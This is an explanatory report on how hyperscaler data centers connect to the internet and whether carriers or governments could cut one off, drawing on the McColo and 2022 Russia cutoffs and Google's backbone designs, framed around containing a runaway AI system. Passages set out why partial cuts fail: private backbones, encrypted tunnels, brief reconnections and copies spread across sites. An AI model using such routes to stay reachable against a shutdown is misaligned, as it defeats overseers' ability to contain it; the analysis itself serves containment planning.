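# Private cloud backbones and who can still cut off a data center

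## How a data center is connected, and what cutting it off means

A data center is a building full of computers whose users are somewhere else, so it depends on cables to the outside and on agreements with whoever is at the other end. Many data centers get all their connections from a carrier, a company that sells internet service, network capacity or bare fiber. If the carrier ends its service, nobody outside can reach the data center. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, however, are hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers and networks on a worldwide scale. They carry much of their traffic on fiber that they own or lease, and they pass it directly to the networks that serve users. If a government or a carrier wanted one of their AI data centers off the network and the owner would not help, what could it disconnect?

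Some emergency plans for a runaway AI system assume that someone outside a data center can cut it off. Whether that person can do so depends on which connections the building has, who controls each one, and what the outsider wants to separate the building from.

### The path of a user's request

When a person at home sends a question to a chatbot running in a hyperscaler's data center, their laptop splits the message into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. The packets enter an access network, which connects homes, offices and phones and so controls the last stretch to users. This network usually belongs to a telephone, cable or mobile company, and the subscriber can avoid it only by taking out a second subscription with another provider. BEREC (2024), the body in which Europe's telecom regulators cooperate, describes a "termination monopoly", meaning that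 a service typically has only one route to a given access provider's users, however many routes it has across the rest of the internet.

The access network and the hyperscaler's network are each an autonomous system, a network under one operator's control with its own number and routing policy. Cloudflare's *What is an autonomous system?* cites estimates that more than 90,000 of these numbers are in use, and no operator connects directly to every other. Routers at the borders therefore use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each network can reach. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) defines a route as a set of destination addresses together with the attributes of a path to them. A network announces to its neighbors routes that it uses itself, and the neighbors may announce them onward. After a few such steps, a router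 in the access network has an entry for the chatbot's address that lists the next network to send the packet to. An operator can choose that neighbor but cannot use BGP to dictate the path beyond it.

Whether a neighbor announces a route onward depends mostly on who pays whom. In transit, a customer pays a carrier to connect it to the whole internet. In peering, two networks exchange traffic for themselves and their customers, usually without payment. *BGP Role model* (Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang) states that a network should announce a route learned from a peer, or from its own transit provider, only to its customers. *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues) writes the same rule into a technical standard as a prohibition.

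So peering doesn't replace lost transit. If a data center's only transit carrier drops it, its peers will still exchange traffic with it for their own customers, but they won't carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. This limit comes from contracts and router settings, so a peer with spare capacity and its own route to the rest of the internet could agree to sell the data center transit over the existing cable.

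An internet exchange, or IXP, is a shared switching platform where many networks peer. A member takes a port on the switch and can peer through it with any other member that agrees. Under IX-F's *Definition of an Internet Exchange Point*, traffic between two members need not pass through any third autonomous system. The exchange's operator supplies the switch but does not sell access to the rest of the internet. Networks with a lot of traffic for each other often install a private interconnect, or PNI, a dedicated cable between their routers that bypasses any exchange. DrPeering's *What is Private Peering?* uses a broader definition that includes a virtual circuit between two members of an exchange. The narrower definition is more useful for working out who can cut a connection, because a virtual circuit of this kind would fail along with the exchange.

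The packet reaches an edge site, or point of presence, in one of these ways. An edge site is where a private backbone meets other networks. The private backbone is the long-distance network that links one company's data centers and edge sites and carries only traffic that the company admits. The edge site may be a few miles from the user and an ocean away from the data center. Google Cloud's *Network Service Tiers overview* describes two services. In the default service, Google announces its customers' addresses on equal terms at edge sites all over the world. This encourages other networks to hand packets over close to the user, and Google's backbone carries them most of the distance. In a cheaper service, Google favors the edge sites near the data center, and outside networks carry the packets most of the distance instead. The chatbot's answer travels back over the backbone to an edge site,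 which may not be the one where the question came in.

Some requests are answered before they reach the data center. Google's *Data Centers* describes servers that Google supplies and access networks install inside their own systems, which hold temporary copies of popular material such as YouTube videos. If the data center were cut off, those copies would remain available for a while. A chatbot has to compute each answer afresh, so requests to it must reach the data center.

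### A transfer between two of the company's own sites

If the company copies a trained model from this data center to another one it runs, the packets travel over its private backbone the whole way. They cross no access network, transit carrier or exchange, and no other operator's BGP policy affects their route. Google Cloud also designs its network to keep traffic between its customers' virtual machines inside it, even when the machines use public IP addresses.

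A hyperscaler's backbone may still use fiber that belongs to another company. Where the hyperscaler has no cable of its own, it can lease capacity from a carrier, which runs the equipment and can switch the service off from a control room. It can also buy or lease dark fiber, which comes without equipment, and install its own equipment to light it. The carrier then can't switch the service off remotely and would have to send someone to disconnect the strands. The contract is often an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right to particular fibers or capacity that works much like ownership. IRUs commonly run for 20 to 30 years, and "indefeasible" means that the seller cannot annul the right.

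### Withdrawing a route and unplugging a cable

Operators can stop carrying each other's traffic without touching any hardware or turning off the light in the fiber. Rekhter and colleagues list three methods for taking a route out of service. A router can send its neighbor a message that marks the addresses as withdrawn, announce a replacement route to the same addresses, or close the BGP connection, which removes every route the two routers had announced to each other.

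A carrier can stop announcing some or all of a data center's addresses to the rest of the internet, and it can reverse this withdrawal by announcing them again. A withdrawal alone affects only incoming traffic, because other networks lose their path to those addresses through that carrier. The data center can still send packets out over the carrier's link unless the carrier filters them too. If replies can return another way, such as through a second carrier, two-way communication continues.

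Unplugging a cable stops everything that ran over it in both directions, including private circuits that never depended on BGP with outsiders. It also withdraws the routes, because the routers at the two ends close their connection when they stop receiving the messages that confirm it. Withdrawing a route leaves the cable working, however, and people who control the routers at both ends can set up a path over it by hand. An official who distrusts the owner would therefore want the cable unplugged.

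An exchange operator can shut a network's port or, if the exchange runs a route server, drop the network from it. A route server is a machine that relays the members' routes so that each member needs only one BGP session to get them all. A network dropped from the route server can still set up sessions with other members one by one across the same switch. Shutting the port ends all of those sessions.

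Route withdrawal is also difficult to aim at one building because BGP works with addresses, and an address need not correspond to a single place. Google Cloud offers global addresses, each of which can lead to machines in regions around the world. If an outside network dropped its route to such an address, its users would lose access to the service at every site rather than only at the one data center. Google's regional addresses are narrower targets because they belong to machines in a single region.

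### Cut off from what?

Isolating a data center can mean cutting it off from users, from the public internet or from the company's other sites. An outsider has to cut different connections in each case.

Access networks are the ones that can isolate a site from its users. Each can block the chatbot's addresses, but only for its own subscribers. A government would have to order every access network under its jurisdiction to block them, and it could do little about users abroad. The machines in the building would be mostly unaffected, since they could still fetch web pages, use other companies' services and exchange files with sister sites.

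Isolating a data center from the public internet takes much more. Someone has to close the site's transit, exchange ports and private interconnects, and even that leaves the backbone, which leads to the same company's edge sites in other cities and countries. Google Cloud says that, as an ordinary response to trouble, traffic that cannot use the closest exit may leave through another, possibly in a different region. An outsider would have to either sever the building from the backbone or close the company's exits everywhere, which would cut off far more than one data center.

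To isolate the site from the company's other sites, an outsider has to cut every private fiber path to them. One cut is unlikely to be enough. Google Cloud, for example, provisions at least three independent paths between any two points on its network. If the site keeps any connection to the public internet, its operators can also run an encrypted tunnel over it to a sister site. Likewise, a site cut off only from the public internet can still reach it through the backbone. Without the owner's help, completely cutting the site off from either the public internet or its sister sites is therefore nearly the same job as cutting every fiber that leaves the building. A cooperative owner can block either connection separately by changing its router settings.

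The links between sites matter most when copies of an AI system, or parts of a training run, are spread across several data centers. If ten data centers each run a copy, cutting one off from users leaves nine in service. While the backbone is up, the isolated data center can still send its data to the other nine, which have their own connections to outside networks.

Training is also spreading across multiple data centers, which *ScaleAcross* (2026) attributes to the limits of a single data center in computing density, power and heat. How much a cut would achieve depends on how the engineers have divided the work, and *PowerScale* (2026) describes two ways to divide it. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" divides the model, so that each site computes a part and passes intermediate results to the others over dedicated links. Without those links, the sites cannot complete a training step together.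 A tunnel over the public internet would be a poor substitute, because this kind of training is "highly inefficient and brittle" over a standard long-distance network, according to *PowerScale*. *GeoPipe* (2025) similarly notes that slow links hold up all the other machines. Its test used 64 processors in three data centers, connected by an optical network set up for predictable delay and no lost packets.

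The alternative is federated learning, which divides the data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its local data, and the sites combine their results in synchronized rounds. Cutting the links stops the combining, but every site still has a model and can keep training it alone, so the run would split into several rather than halt as it would under the other approach.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A data center moves 100 units of traffic. Of these, 70 go to and from sister sites on private fiber, 25 cross private interconnects, 4 pass through internet exchanges and 1 goes by transit.

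If the transit carrier ends its service to the site, one unit of traffic loses its path. The site's peers will not carry it, because it is bound for networks that are not their customers. But a sister site buys transit from a different carrier, so the backbone takes the unit there, and it leaves through that site's edge some milliseconds later than before.

Next the exchanges shut the site's ports, and another 4 units lose their path. The sister sites connect to many of the same networks at other exchanges and can reach others by transit, so 3 of these 4 units leave through a sister site's edge. Suppose the last one belongs to small local networks whose only other connection is a transit link that is already full. That unit is lost until somebody adds capacity. In total, 5 units have lost their path so far, and 4 of them have left through a sister site.

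The figure of 5 in 100 slightly understates the effect on the company, because 70 of the 100 units never leave its own network. The 5 units are a sixth of the 30 it exchanges with outsiders, and the 1 unit that stays lost is about 3 percent. The example also assumes that the carrier acts against only one site. If the carrier also served the sister sites and dropped the company everywhere, the company would have to find transit elsewhere. Even then, it could still reach much of the internet without the carrier. *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters* (2023) cites an earlier measurement in which cloud providers could reach over 76 percent of the internet without the upper two tiers of carriers.

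None of this isolates the site, and traffic volume is the wrong measure of isolation. Prompts and answers are mostly text and need very little bandwidth, so one low-capacity connection may be enough for someone to operate a system from far away. A carrier can hurt a customer's business by stopping a lot of its traffic, but a government that wants to contain an AI system has to stop all of it.

### Leverage, and how it changes with time

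Leverage is the harm a third party can do by withdrawing service, minus what the customer can restore by other routes. If we use lost traffic as a rough measure of harm, the transit carrier in the example has a leverage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the exchanges have 4 − 3 = 1. When several parties act together, their combined leverage is not simply the sum of these figures. Some of the exchange traffic got out by transit at a sister site, and less of it would have been restored if the carrier there had withdrawn at the same time.

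A customer's ability to restore service after being cut off depends on its alternatives. BEREC lists switching from one type of connection to another, switching providers, using several providers at once, and building its own infrastructure. A hyperscaler can do all of these if a transit carrier or an exchange cuts it off. They help less if an access network does, because every alternative route still has to end at that network's border. Transit is also a weak substitute for a direct connection when a service needs high bandwidth and short delays.

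The capacity lost in a cutoff and the capacity the customer has restored both change with time. At first the customer has restored nothing, because its routers haven't settled on new paths. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) reports measurements of this delay inside a network of 11 routers, where packets can keep heading for an exit that no longer works. Of the BGP events in the test, withdrawals consistently caused the longest interruptions. Once the routers have settled, the customer can use whatever spare paths it already had, but anything more requires new ones. A cable between two routers in the same building may take days or weeks to arrange, and a new long-distance fiber route can take years.

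To extend the invented example, suppose the routers need two minutes to settle and the missing local capacity takes 30 days to install. The company loses 5 units for two minutes, or 10 unit-minutes, and then 1 unit for 30 days, or 43,200 unit-minutes. In a commercial dispute, the longer loss matters more. But an official who needs to stop something within the hour achieves little, because 95 percent of the traffic still flows during the first two minutes and 99 percent flows after that.

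Advance warning also reduces leverage. A customer with 60 days' notice can install the missing capacity before the cut, and one that expects trouble can build its own routes years ahead. But BEREC argues that as streaming and cloud services have grown, bargaining power over their traffic has shifted toward the access networks, because transit is often inadequate for these services.

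## Carriers that cut off their customers: McColo in 2008 and Russian networks in 2022

Carriers have sometimes cut off customers to stop what they were doing, or might do, over the network. In November 2008, two carriers took McColo, a small hosting company in California, off the internet about a day after they received evidence against it. In March 2022, two of the world's largest carriers and a major internet exchange withdrew service from Russian networks, but those networks stayed online. Comparing the two cases helps explain when a carrier can isolate a customer.

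### McColo loses both of its carriers

McColo rented out servers and internet addresses from an office tower in downtown San Jose. Some of its customers ran botnets, which are networks of hijacked PCs controlled remotely. The PCs, scattered around the world, sent the spam, while McColo housed the servers that controlled them. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, Krebs (2008) lists Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail among the botnets that researchers linked to the building. According to figures from the security firm Marshal8e6, reported in eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock together sent nearly 70 percent of the world's spam just before the cutoff.

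Researchers at HostExploit, SecureWorks and other groups had collected the evidence. On Monday, November 10, Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, presented it to McColo's only two carriers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. Benny Ng, a director at Hurricane Electric, said the company looked into the matter and ended all its connections to McColo "within the hour", according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. Global Crossing also cut McColo off but refused to comment. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that the email security firm IronPort saw McColo's connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday.

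Nobody had charged McColo with a crime. A federal official told Krebs that it was difficult to build a case that would convince a jury, so the carriers acted on their own judgment. They could have acted much earlier. In *Another one bytes the dust* (2008), Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, complained that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. Ng defended Hurricane Electric by saying that it doesn't read its customers' traffic, and that the blacklists it monitored would not have flagged the control servers because those lists record the addresses that send spam.

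Spam fell at once, but estimates of the drop vary widely. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) gives IronPort's estimate as roughly 66 percent by Tuesday evening, while Computerworld's report gives it as "more than 40%". Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60 percent and had seen other figures from 5 to 90 percent. It suspected that the low figures came from places that counted spam only after their filters had discarded most of the botnet mail.

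Cloudmark, which filters mail for large internet providers, was the main dissenter. It told The Register (2008) that it saw fewer connections but little change in volume, and concluded that the biggest spammers had escaped. Spamhaus's explanation could account for some of this, and Adam O'Donnell of Cloudmark told Krebs that people with very good filters probably didn't benefit from the shutdown. Clayton, in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, later confirmed the drop in email arriving at a medium-sized British provider. A fall of 40 to 66 percent in attempted deliveries fits most of this evidence.

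### A few hours back online

McColo got back online on Saturday, November 15. Spamhaus reports that a bandwidth reseller, which had apparently not heard the news, connected it to the San Jose node of Telia, a European carrier. McColo had not moved its servers, and they came back at the same internet addresses, where the hijacked PCs were still trying to reach their control servers.

Telia ended McColo's connection after a few hours, under pressure from security researchers. The security firm FireEye estimated that Rustock's operators may have regained 10,000 to 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 PCs in that time, and Spamhaus saw bots controlled from McColo's servers sending spam again.

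McColo then stayed disconnected, but spam volumes began to rise again two weeks after the original cutoff. By the second half of March 2009 they had returned to their old level, according to Google data in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that total volume had recovered, despite some reduction in 87 percent of spam-sending regions.

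The carriers isolated the building, but that only interrupted the operations inside it, because the botnets' operators could move their control servers elsewhere. Many of those servers had already moved to McColo from Intercage, another American host that had recently gone offline, and Spamhaus saw some control functions move to Russia within days of the McColo cutoff. Srizbi's code also seemed to include instructions for contacting other servers if the first ones disappeared, according to American Banker's *Spam Takes a Holiday With Host Takedown*.

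### Cogent, Lumen and LINX withdraw from Russian networks

Cogent is a Washington-based carrier large enough that it pays no other carrier for transit. On March 3, 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, it emailed its Russian customers that it would end all their services at 5 p.m. GMT the next day. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) reproduces the letter, which cited economic sanctions and the "increasingly uncertain security situation". Cogent's chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, told Iyengar (2022, *‘This is different’*) that the aim was to prevent cyberattacks through Cogent's network and that the decision covered about 25 customers.

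The mobile operator VEON and the fiber backbone operator Transtelecom lost Cogent's service five minutes after the deadline. But the state carrier Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon were still using it on March 7. Cogent was cutting customers off gradually, and some had asked for several days to find other suppliers, according to Benton Institute's *Key US provider of Internet to Russia cuts service there*.

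Lumen, a Louisiana carrier that also sells fiber, was the largest international supplier of transit to Russia. On March 7 it stopped selling new services there, and a day later it announced that it would leave altogether, as Krebs on Security (2022) reported. Lumen cited "increased security risk inside Russia" and said that it had disconnected its physical network in the country "all the way down to the hardware". It added that it still served internet providers outside Russia that routed traffic into the country.

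That exception was large, and Cogent made a similar one. Bajak and Ortutay (2022), in *War censorship exposes Putin's leaky internet controls*, reported that Cogent had cut its direct connections inside Russia but kept those with subsidiaries of Russian providers at exchanges abroad. Measurements from the following days agree with this. On March 7, the network monitoring firm ThousandEyes traced packets from Atlanta across Cogent's network to Frankfurt, where Rostelecom took them over (*Russia and the Global Internet*, 2022). The firm also compared routing tables from 32 monitoring points on February 8 and March 8. Cogent appeared as the last network before Rostelecom over 140 percent more often on the later date, while Lumen appeared slightly less often but was still the most frequent. These counts of routes don't measure how much traffic either carrier was moving, but they rule out a complete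 break.

In *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (2022), Emile Aben of the RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, looked at a longer period. He counted the direct links between big carriers and Russian networks from February 1 to March 19. Cogent lost eight and gained none, while Lumen lost seven and gained two. He found no evidence that any of the major junctions between Cogent and Rostelecom had disappeared.

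On March 11, the London Internet Exchange (LINX) suspended MegaFon and Rostelecom and stopped all services to them with immediate effect. LINX's chairman, Pieter Knook, explained in an email to members that the board had taken advice on sanctions against certain people and the companies they own or control, according to Data Center Dynamics' *London Internet Exchange disconnects Megafon and Rostelecom*. LINX also began asking selected other members about their ultimate ownership, according to InternetNews.me's *LINX Suspends Two Russian Members due to Sanctions* (2022). Rostelecom replied that it had alternative routes. MegaFon said it had already been moving its traffic away from LINX and had planned to leave that year.

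Aben's measurements mostly support the two companies' accounts, though both had an obvious motive to play the matter down. On March 11 he tracked a set of paths that had run through MegaFon's port at LINX the day before. At around 16:00 UTC most of them left that port, some for other members' ports at LINX and others for exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. About a quarter of the paths still went through MegaFon's network, and the rest now ran through other carriers, including Rostelecom, which LINX had suspended the same day. Aben saw no significant change in whether the destinations could be reached.

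Little changed over the next seven weeks. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) compared the route servers' tables at five exchanges on February 19 and April 29. LINX had lost 109 of its 2,886 Russian networks but gained more than that, so the total grew. Its tables still included routes that passed through MegaFon and Rostelecom. The study found no substantial loss of connectivity for Russia at any of the five exchanges.

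The withdrawals may have slowed traffic, however, which a routing table doesn't show. Before the invasion, delays on Rostelecom's and Transtelecom's networks barely varied. Afterward Aben saw them rise and fall with the time of day, which is typical of a network becoming congested. The main access network in Kazakhstan, where users depend heavily on Russian carriers, began to show the same pattern.

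The Russian case is also a weak test of what carriers could do to isolate a country, because none of the three was trying to isolate Russia. Schaeffer told Bajak and Ortutay that Cogent had "no desire to cut off Russian individuals", and LINX told its members that its measures targeted people under sanctions.

### What made the difference

McColo bought its connections from two carriers, so two decisions were enough to take it offline. Either carrier acting alone would probably have achieved very little. Instructions to a botnet need far less capacity than the spam itself, and the remaining carrier could have delivered them. Each carrier's leverage was therefore close to zero on its own, while the two together could stop everything. For Rostelecom, the loss of Cogent would still have left Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Lumen and Arelion, among others, by Madory's account. (Arelion is the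 new name of Telia, the carrier that briefly reconnected McColo.)

A customer can generally choose from more suppliers if its own network extends farther. McColo apparently had no long-distance fiber, so it needed someone in San Jose to sell it a connection. Rostelecom and Transtelecom run national fiber backbones, and Russian carriers also connect with foreign ones in cities such as Frankfurt, Stockholm and Copenhagen. When Cogent closed its connections inside Russia, a Russian carrier could hand over its traffic in one of those cities instead, in some cases to Cogent itself. The Russian government was counting on the same advantage in June 2022, when its digital minister said Rostelecom could redirect traffic through Asia if all the European exchanges closed to Russian providers. The exchanges were still open to them when TASS's *Russia unveils Internet traffic backup plan* reported this.

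Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing cut off McColo at nearly the same time, after the same reporter showed them the same evidence. In 2022, Cogent, Lumen and LINX announced their withdrawals over eight days, each with its own exceptions. A carrier that leaves alone mostly sends business to its competitors. Before Lumen announced its withdrawal, Madory pointed out that it might be carrying more Russian traffic because Cogent was leaving. Other major carriers in Europe and Asia kept serving Russia throughout, according to Bajak and Ortutay.

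Even when carriers act together, the cutoff works only if every other carrier also refuses the customer. McColo's Saturday reconnection is close to a controlled test of this, because both of its old carriers were still refusing service and it still had no long-distance fiber, yet a single reseller was enough to put the control servers back online. The cutoff held afterward because security researchers noticed the new connection and pressed Telia to end it. If no one watches for new connections, a boycott like this could fail without the participating carriers knowing.

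Two cases can't show how much each of these circumstances matters by itself, since McColo had all of them against it and the large Russian carriers had none. The circumstances probably amount to a single requirement, that carriers close every path the customer has or can buy in time. A customer with few suppliers and no long-distance fiber has so few paths that a few carriers can close them all.

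### Neither target was a hyperscaler

These cases may have little bearing on Google or Microsoft. McColo was a small company in one building, and few legitimate businesses would have missed it, whereas a carrier that disconnected a hyperscaler would anger its own subscribers. The Russian targets were national telephone companies. Several of them own access networks that serve millions of people, but a hyperscaler has to reach its users through other companies' access networks. In that respect, a hyperscaler may be more vulnerable than the Russian case suggests.

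The objection is fair, and it means we can't use either case to predict how much traffic a hyperscaler would lose. But the Russian networks are a reasonable comparison for isolation from the public internet, because they survived by carrying traffic across their own networks to places where someone would still accept it. A hyperscaler's private backbone does this for each of its data centers. It is also more dependable than the replacement connection McColo got from Telia. Telia had little reason to keep McColo as a customer, and outsiders persuaded it to end the connection within hours. Other carriers can't put the same pressure on a company to disconnect its own building.

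In these cases, getting carriers to decide on a disconnection also took much longer than carrying it out. The decision took from a week in Cogent's case to several years in McColo's, but Hurricane Electric then needed less than an hour to act, and Cogent dropped VEON and Transtelecom within minutes of its deadline. Rerouting can be as fast as the cut when other paths already exist, as it was on the afternoon that LINX suspended MegaFon. McColo had no other paths and needed four days to find one.

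To contain an AI system this way, an official would need the carriers' agreement before the emergency. The carriers couldn't give the customer a day's notice, as Cogent did, or let it reconnect even briefly. McColo's few hours back online on a Saturday may have been enough for Rustock's operators to recover a tenth of their machines.

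## Google's private backbone

Google's backbone gives its data centers the kind of alternatives that Rostelecom had in 2022 because of its fiber, but on a much larger scale. Google's engineers have published unusually detailed accounts of how the backbone works. From these accounts, which cover more than a decade, readers can work out what happens when a cable breaks, a site fails or a supplier leaves.

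### B4, between the data centers

For years Google ran two long-distance networks. B4 connected its data centers to each other, and B2 connected the data centers to Google's edge sites. *B4*, a 2013 paper by Jain, Kumar and colleagues, explains that the two jobs were too different for one design. B2 had to work with many other companies' equipment and be available to users almost all the time. B4 had only a few dozen sites, and most of its traffic was large data transfers that could wait.

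Operators usually fill long-distance links to only 30 or 40 percent, so that the others can take over the traffic when one fails. Google ran the busiest links of B4, its private backbone, at close to 100 percent and averaged 70 percent across all of them. It could do this because it also controlled the programs sending the data. When capacity fell, low-priority transfers slowed down and left room for urgent traffic.

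B4 was an early example of software-defined networking, in which programs on ordinary servers choose the paths traffic takes and instruct fairly simple switches to use them. A central service compared the demand between sites with the available capacity and divided the traffic among several paths. Google kept copies of this service at more than one site. It also kept a conventional routing system running underneath, so engineers could press a "big red button" to turn off the central service and send all traffic by the shortest path.

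Jain and colleagues tested B4 by causing failures and measuring how long traffic between two sites lost packets. Losing one link interrupted traffic for 4 milliseconds, and losing the switch that put packets onto their paths interrupted it for 10 milliseconds. When a switch next to that one failed, the interruption lasted 3.3 seconds, because the switch that put packets onto their paths had to rewrite its entries for several paths, at roughly a tenth of a second each. Losing a controller or the central service caused no packet loss. Each test involved a single failure on a network with other paths available. Jain and colleagues accept that packet loss is inevitable if B4 loses a lot of capacity, because its links have little to spare.

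B4 also had one large unplanned outage. Engineers were moving half the switches at its biggest site when someone gave a new switch the same identification number as an existing one. The two switches sent out conflicting descriptions of the network, the resulting messages overwhelmed the controllers, and the site lost its BGP sessions with remote sites. Traffic on the centrally assigned paths still flowed through the site, because the switches kept following their last instructions. The engineers eventually recovered by moving all traffic off the site, turning off the central service and restarting the controllers. An attempt to isolate a B4 site by disabling its controllers might therefore have left much of its traffic flowing.

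B4 didn't exchange traffic with outside networks, so no transit carrier could harm it by ending service. Google had also built the switches itself from commercially available chips. The owner of any fiber Google leased could disconnect it, but B4 would respond as it did to any other broken link.

B4 became more important after 2013. *B4 and After* (Zhu, Alimi and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was larger than Google's connectivity to the public internet and growing faster. Slides on the same work by Hong, Mandal and colleagues (2018) show traffic growing more than a hundredfold and availability rising from 99 percent toward 99.99 percent. Reaching 99.99 percent would cut downtime from about three and a half days a year to less than an hour.

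### B2 and Espresso, out to the users

B2 used routers from equipment makers, and the routers worked out their paths among themselves. *Taking the Edge off with Espresso* (Yap, Motiwala and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google took over more of the routing decisions at B2's outer edge, where it exchanged traffic with other networks in over 70 metropolitan areas. The big internet routers there were expensive, and even a simple change to their software could take a year to approve. Espresso replaced them with cheaper switches and moved the routing tables onto servers that Google already had at the edge. By 2017, Espresso carried over 22 percent of Google's traffic to the internet.

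BGP shows a network which neighbors can reach an address, but not whether their links are congested. Espresso's global controller therefore combines the BGP routes from all the edge sites with measurements of delay, lost packets and spare capacity. For each group of users and each class of traffic, it ranks the exits from Google's network. If the best exit is too full, some of the traffic goes to the next one. Yap and colleagues found that this delivered 13 percent more user traffic over the same infrastructure than BGP-based routing alone.

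The global controller reacts too slowly to handle a sudden disconnection, so each metropolitan area also has local controllers. Suppose Google sends half of its traffic for a group of users through one carrier and half through another. If the first carrier withdraws its route, the local controller removes that exit from the list of available exits, and the servers send everything through the second. If no exits are left, the servers use a default route chosen by ordinary BGP rules. About 3 percent of an area's traffic typically uses the default routes anyway, which gives Google some assurance that they work. The global controller also reserves capacity for high-priority traffic that has to move after a failure, and lets lower-priority traffic use it until then.

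Espresso moves the traffic in the same way whether the carrier has a breakdown or cancels the contract and unplugs its cable.

Losing a whole edge site is harder to handle, because users' packets must then enter Google's network somewhere else. In Google's default service, many edge sites announce the same addresses, so routers in other networks can send the packets to a different site. The packets may travel farther, and the other sites need enough spare capacity to carry them.

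If Espresso's controllers fail, the equipment keeps using the last instructions that worked, much as B4's switches did. A controller that keeps running but sends bad instructions everywhere is a greater danger. This risk of central control is also relevant to the Facebook outage of 2021. Google tries each new set of instructions on a few servers first and rejects any that would shift traffic in ways its rules don't allow.

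### One network in several shards

Google has since combined B2 and B4 into the Google Global Network. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single software-defined network made up of functional domains, which are parts with separate jobs that communicate through defined interfaces. This should let engineers change one part without redesigning the others. Google moved to the new network over several years, using the sending machines to steer traffic onto it.

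The core of the network consists of physically separate shards, and Google also divides it by region so that a fault in one region is less likely to spread. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, write that each shard has its own control plane (the software that chooses paths), data plane (the equipment that forwards packets) and management plane (the tools engineers use to operate it). If a shard fails, traffic automatically moves to another, according to Google Cloud's *Modern network for AI-era applications and workloads*.

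Subhasree Mandal, who helps lead Google's network technology team, compared this to "offering capacity from multiple ISPs" in Meares (2025), *How we built Cloud WAN to support businesses*. The comparison seems fair for technical failures. A bad software update in one shard should leave the others running, just as a customer with two internet providers can get by when one has an outage. But Google manages all of its shards, whereas two providers would be managed separately. A government could therefore get a data center disconnected by persuading or compelling Google alone, however many shards served the building.

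Separate equipment also doesn't guarantee separate routes. If fibers from two shards share a trench, one excavator can cut both, so one shard can back up the other against a cable cut only if their fibers follow different routes.

The new design also makes Google less dependent on any one equipment maker. Alimi and colleagues describe a hardware strategy based on open standards, so that equipment from different makers can do the same job. Google Research's *Global networking* mentions both Google-designed and vendor-supplied hardware, so Google still buys some of its equipment. A maker that stopped selling to Google could delay expansion or repairs, but equipment already installed would presumably keep working.

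### Rerouting from the sending machines

A large network can repair itself in several ways, and *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute* (Wetherall, Kabbani and colleagues, 2023) gives typical times for each. Switches near a fault can move traffic to a backup path within seconds. Recomputing routes across the whole network takes tens of seconds, and rebalancing the traffic to fit the remaining capacity takes minutes. Sometimes none of these repairs happens, for example because a faulty switch discards packets while still reporting that its port is working.

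With Protective ReRoute, the machine sending the data is the first to respond when a path fails. Many parallel paths connect Google's data centers, and each switch along the way chooses a packet's next link by applying a hash function to the packet's addresses and a number called the flow label. Packets with the same addresses and label normally follow the same path.

If the sending machine doesn't get an acknowledgment in time, it picks a new label at random. The hash function then gives a different result, so the packets very probably take a different path. If that path has also failed, the machine waits and picks another label. It can do this without locating the fault or contacting a controller. The receiving machine can also change the label on its acknowledgments if it keeps receiving the same data.

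If a fault breaks a fraction *p* of the paths in one direction, the chance that an affected connection is still stuck after *N* attempts is *p* to the power *N*. When a quarter of the paths have failed, 25 percent of the affected connections are still stuck after one attempt and about 1.6 percent after three. Inside Google, the first timeout usually comes after tens of milliseconds within a continent and hundreds of milliseconds over longer distances, and the wait grows after each failed attempt. Recovery takes longer when paths have failed in both directions, because the two machines need working paths at the same time.

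In a six-month study of Google's backbones, Wetherall and colleagues found that the technique cut total outage time between pairs of regions by 63 to 84 percent. *Google Cloud Networking under the hood* (Moreno and Wang, 2025) presents the higher figure as up to eight in ten outages avoided, but the study measured total outage time, not the number of outages. Google Cloud now advertises a reduction in outage duration of up to 93 percent.

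Cheng (2025) reports in *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute (PRR)* that the technique had covered all of Google's internal traffic and most cloud traffic for about six years. The default version for cloud customers may miss some packets when one machine is sending to thousands of others in different regions, according to Google Cloud's *Use Protective ReRoute to optimize TCP network resiliency*.

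A partial cut may therefore do very little to isolate a data center. If nine out of ten paths are gone, a connection needs ten attempts on average to find one that works, and ordinary routing would probably remove the broken paths before then. But if every path is gone, *p* equals 1 and no number of attempts will help, because the sending machines can only choose among paths that still exist.

### The size of the network

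In May 2026, Koley and Singh reported that Google's network had more than 10 million kilometers of land and undersea fiber, 43 cloud regions and over 200 edge sites. Enns (2026) gave the same fiber length in April in *What's new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next '26*. A year before that, Meares reported 2 million miles (about 3.2 million kilometers) of "lit fiber". An undated Google Cloud page gives 7.75 million kilometers of land and undersea fiber.

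Meares counted only fiber with equipment sending light through it, while the larger figures may include dark fiber that Google holds in reserve, so Google probably didn't triple its network in a year. All of the figures probably count individual strands, because 10 million kilometers of cable would go around the Earth 250 times. If so, they count a cable's length once for each strand, even though a single cut could disable every strand in the cable. None of the figures separates fiber Google owns from fiber it leases, so they don't show how much of the network another company could take back.

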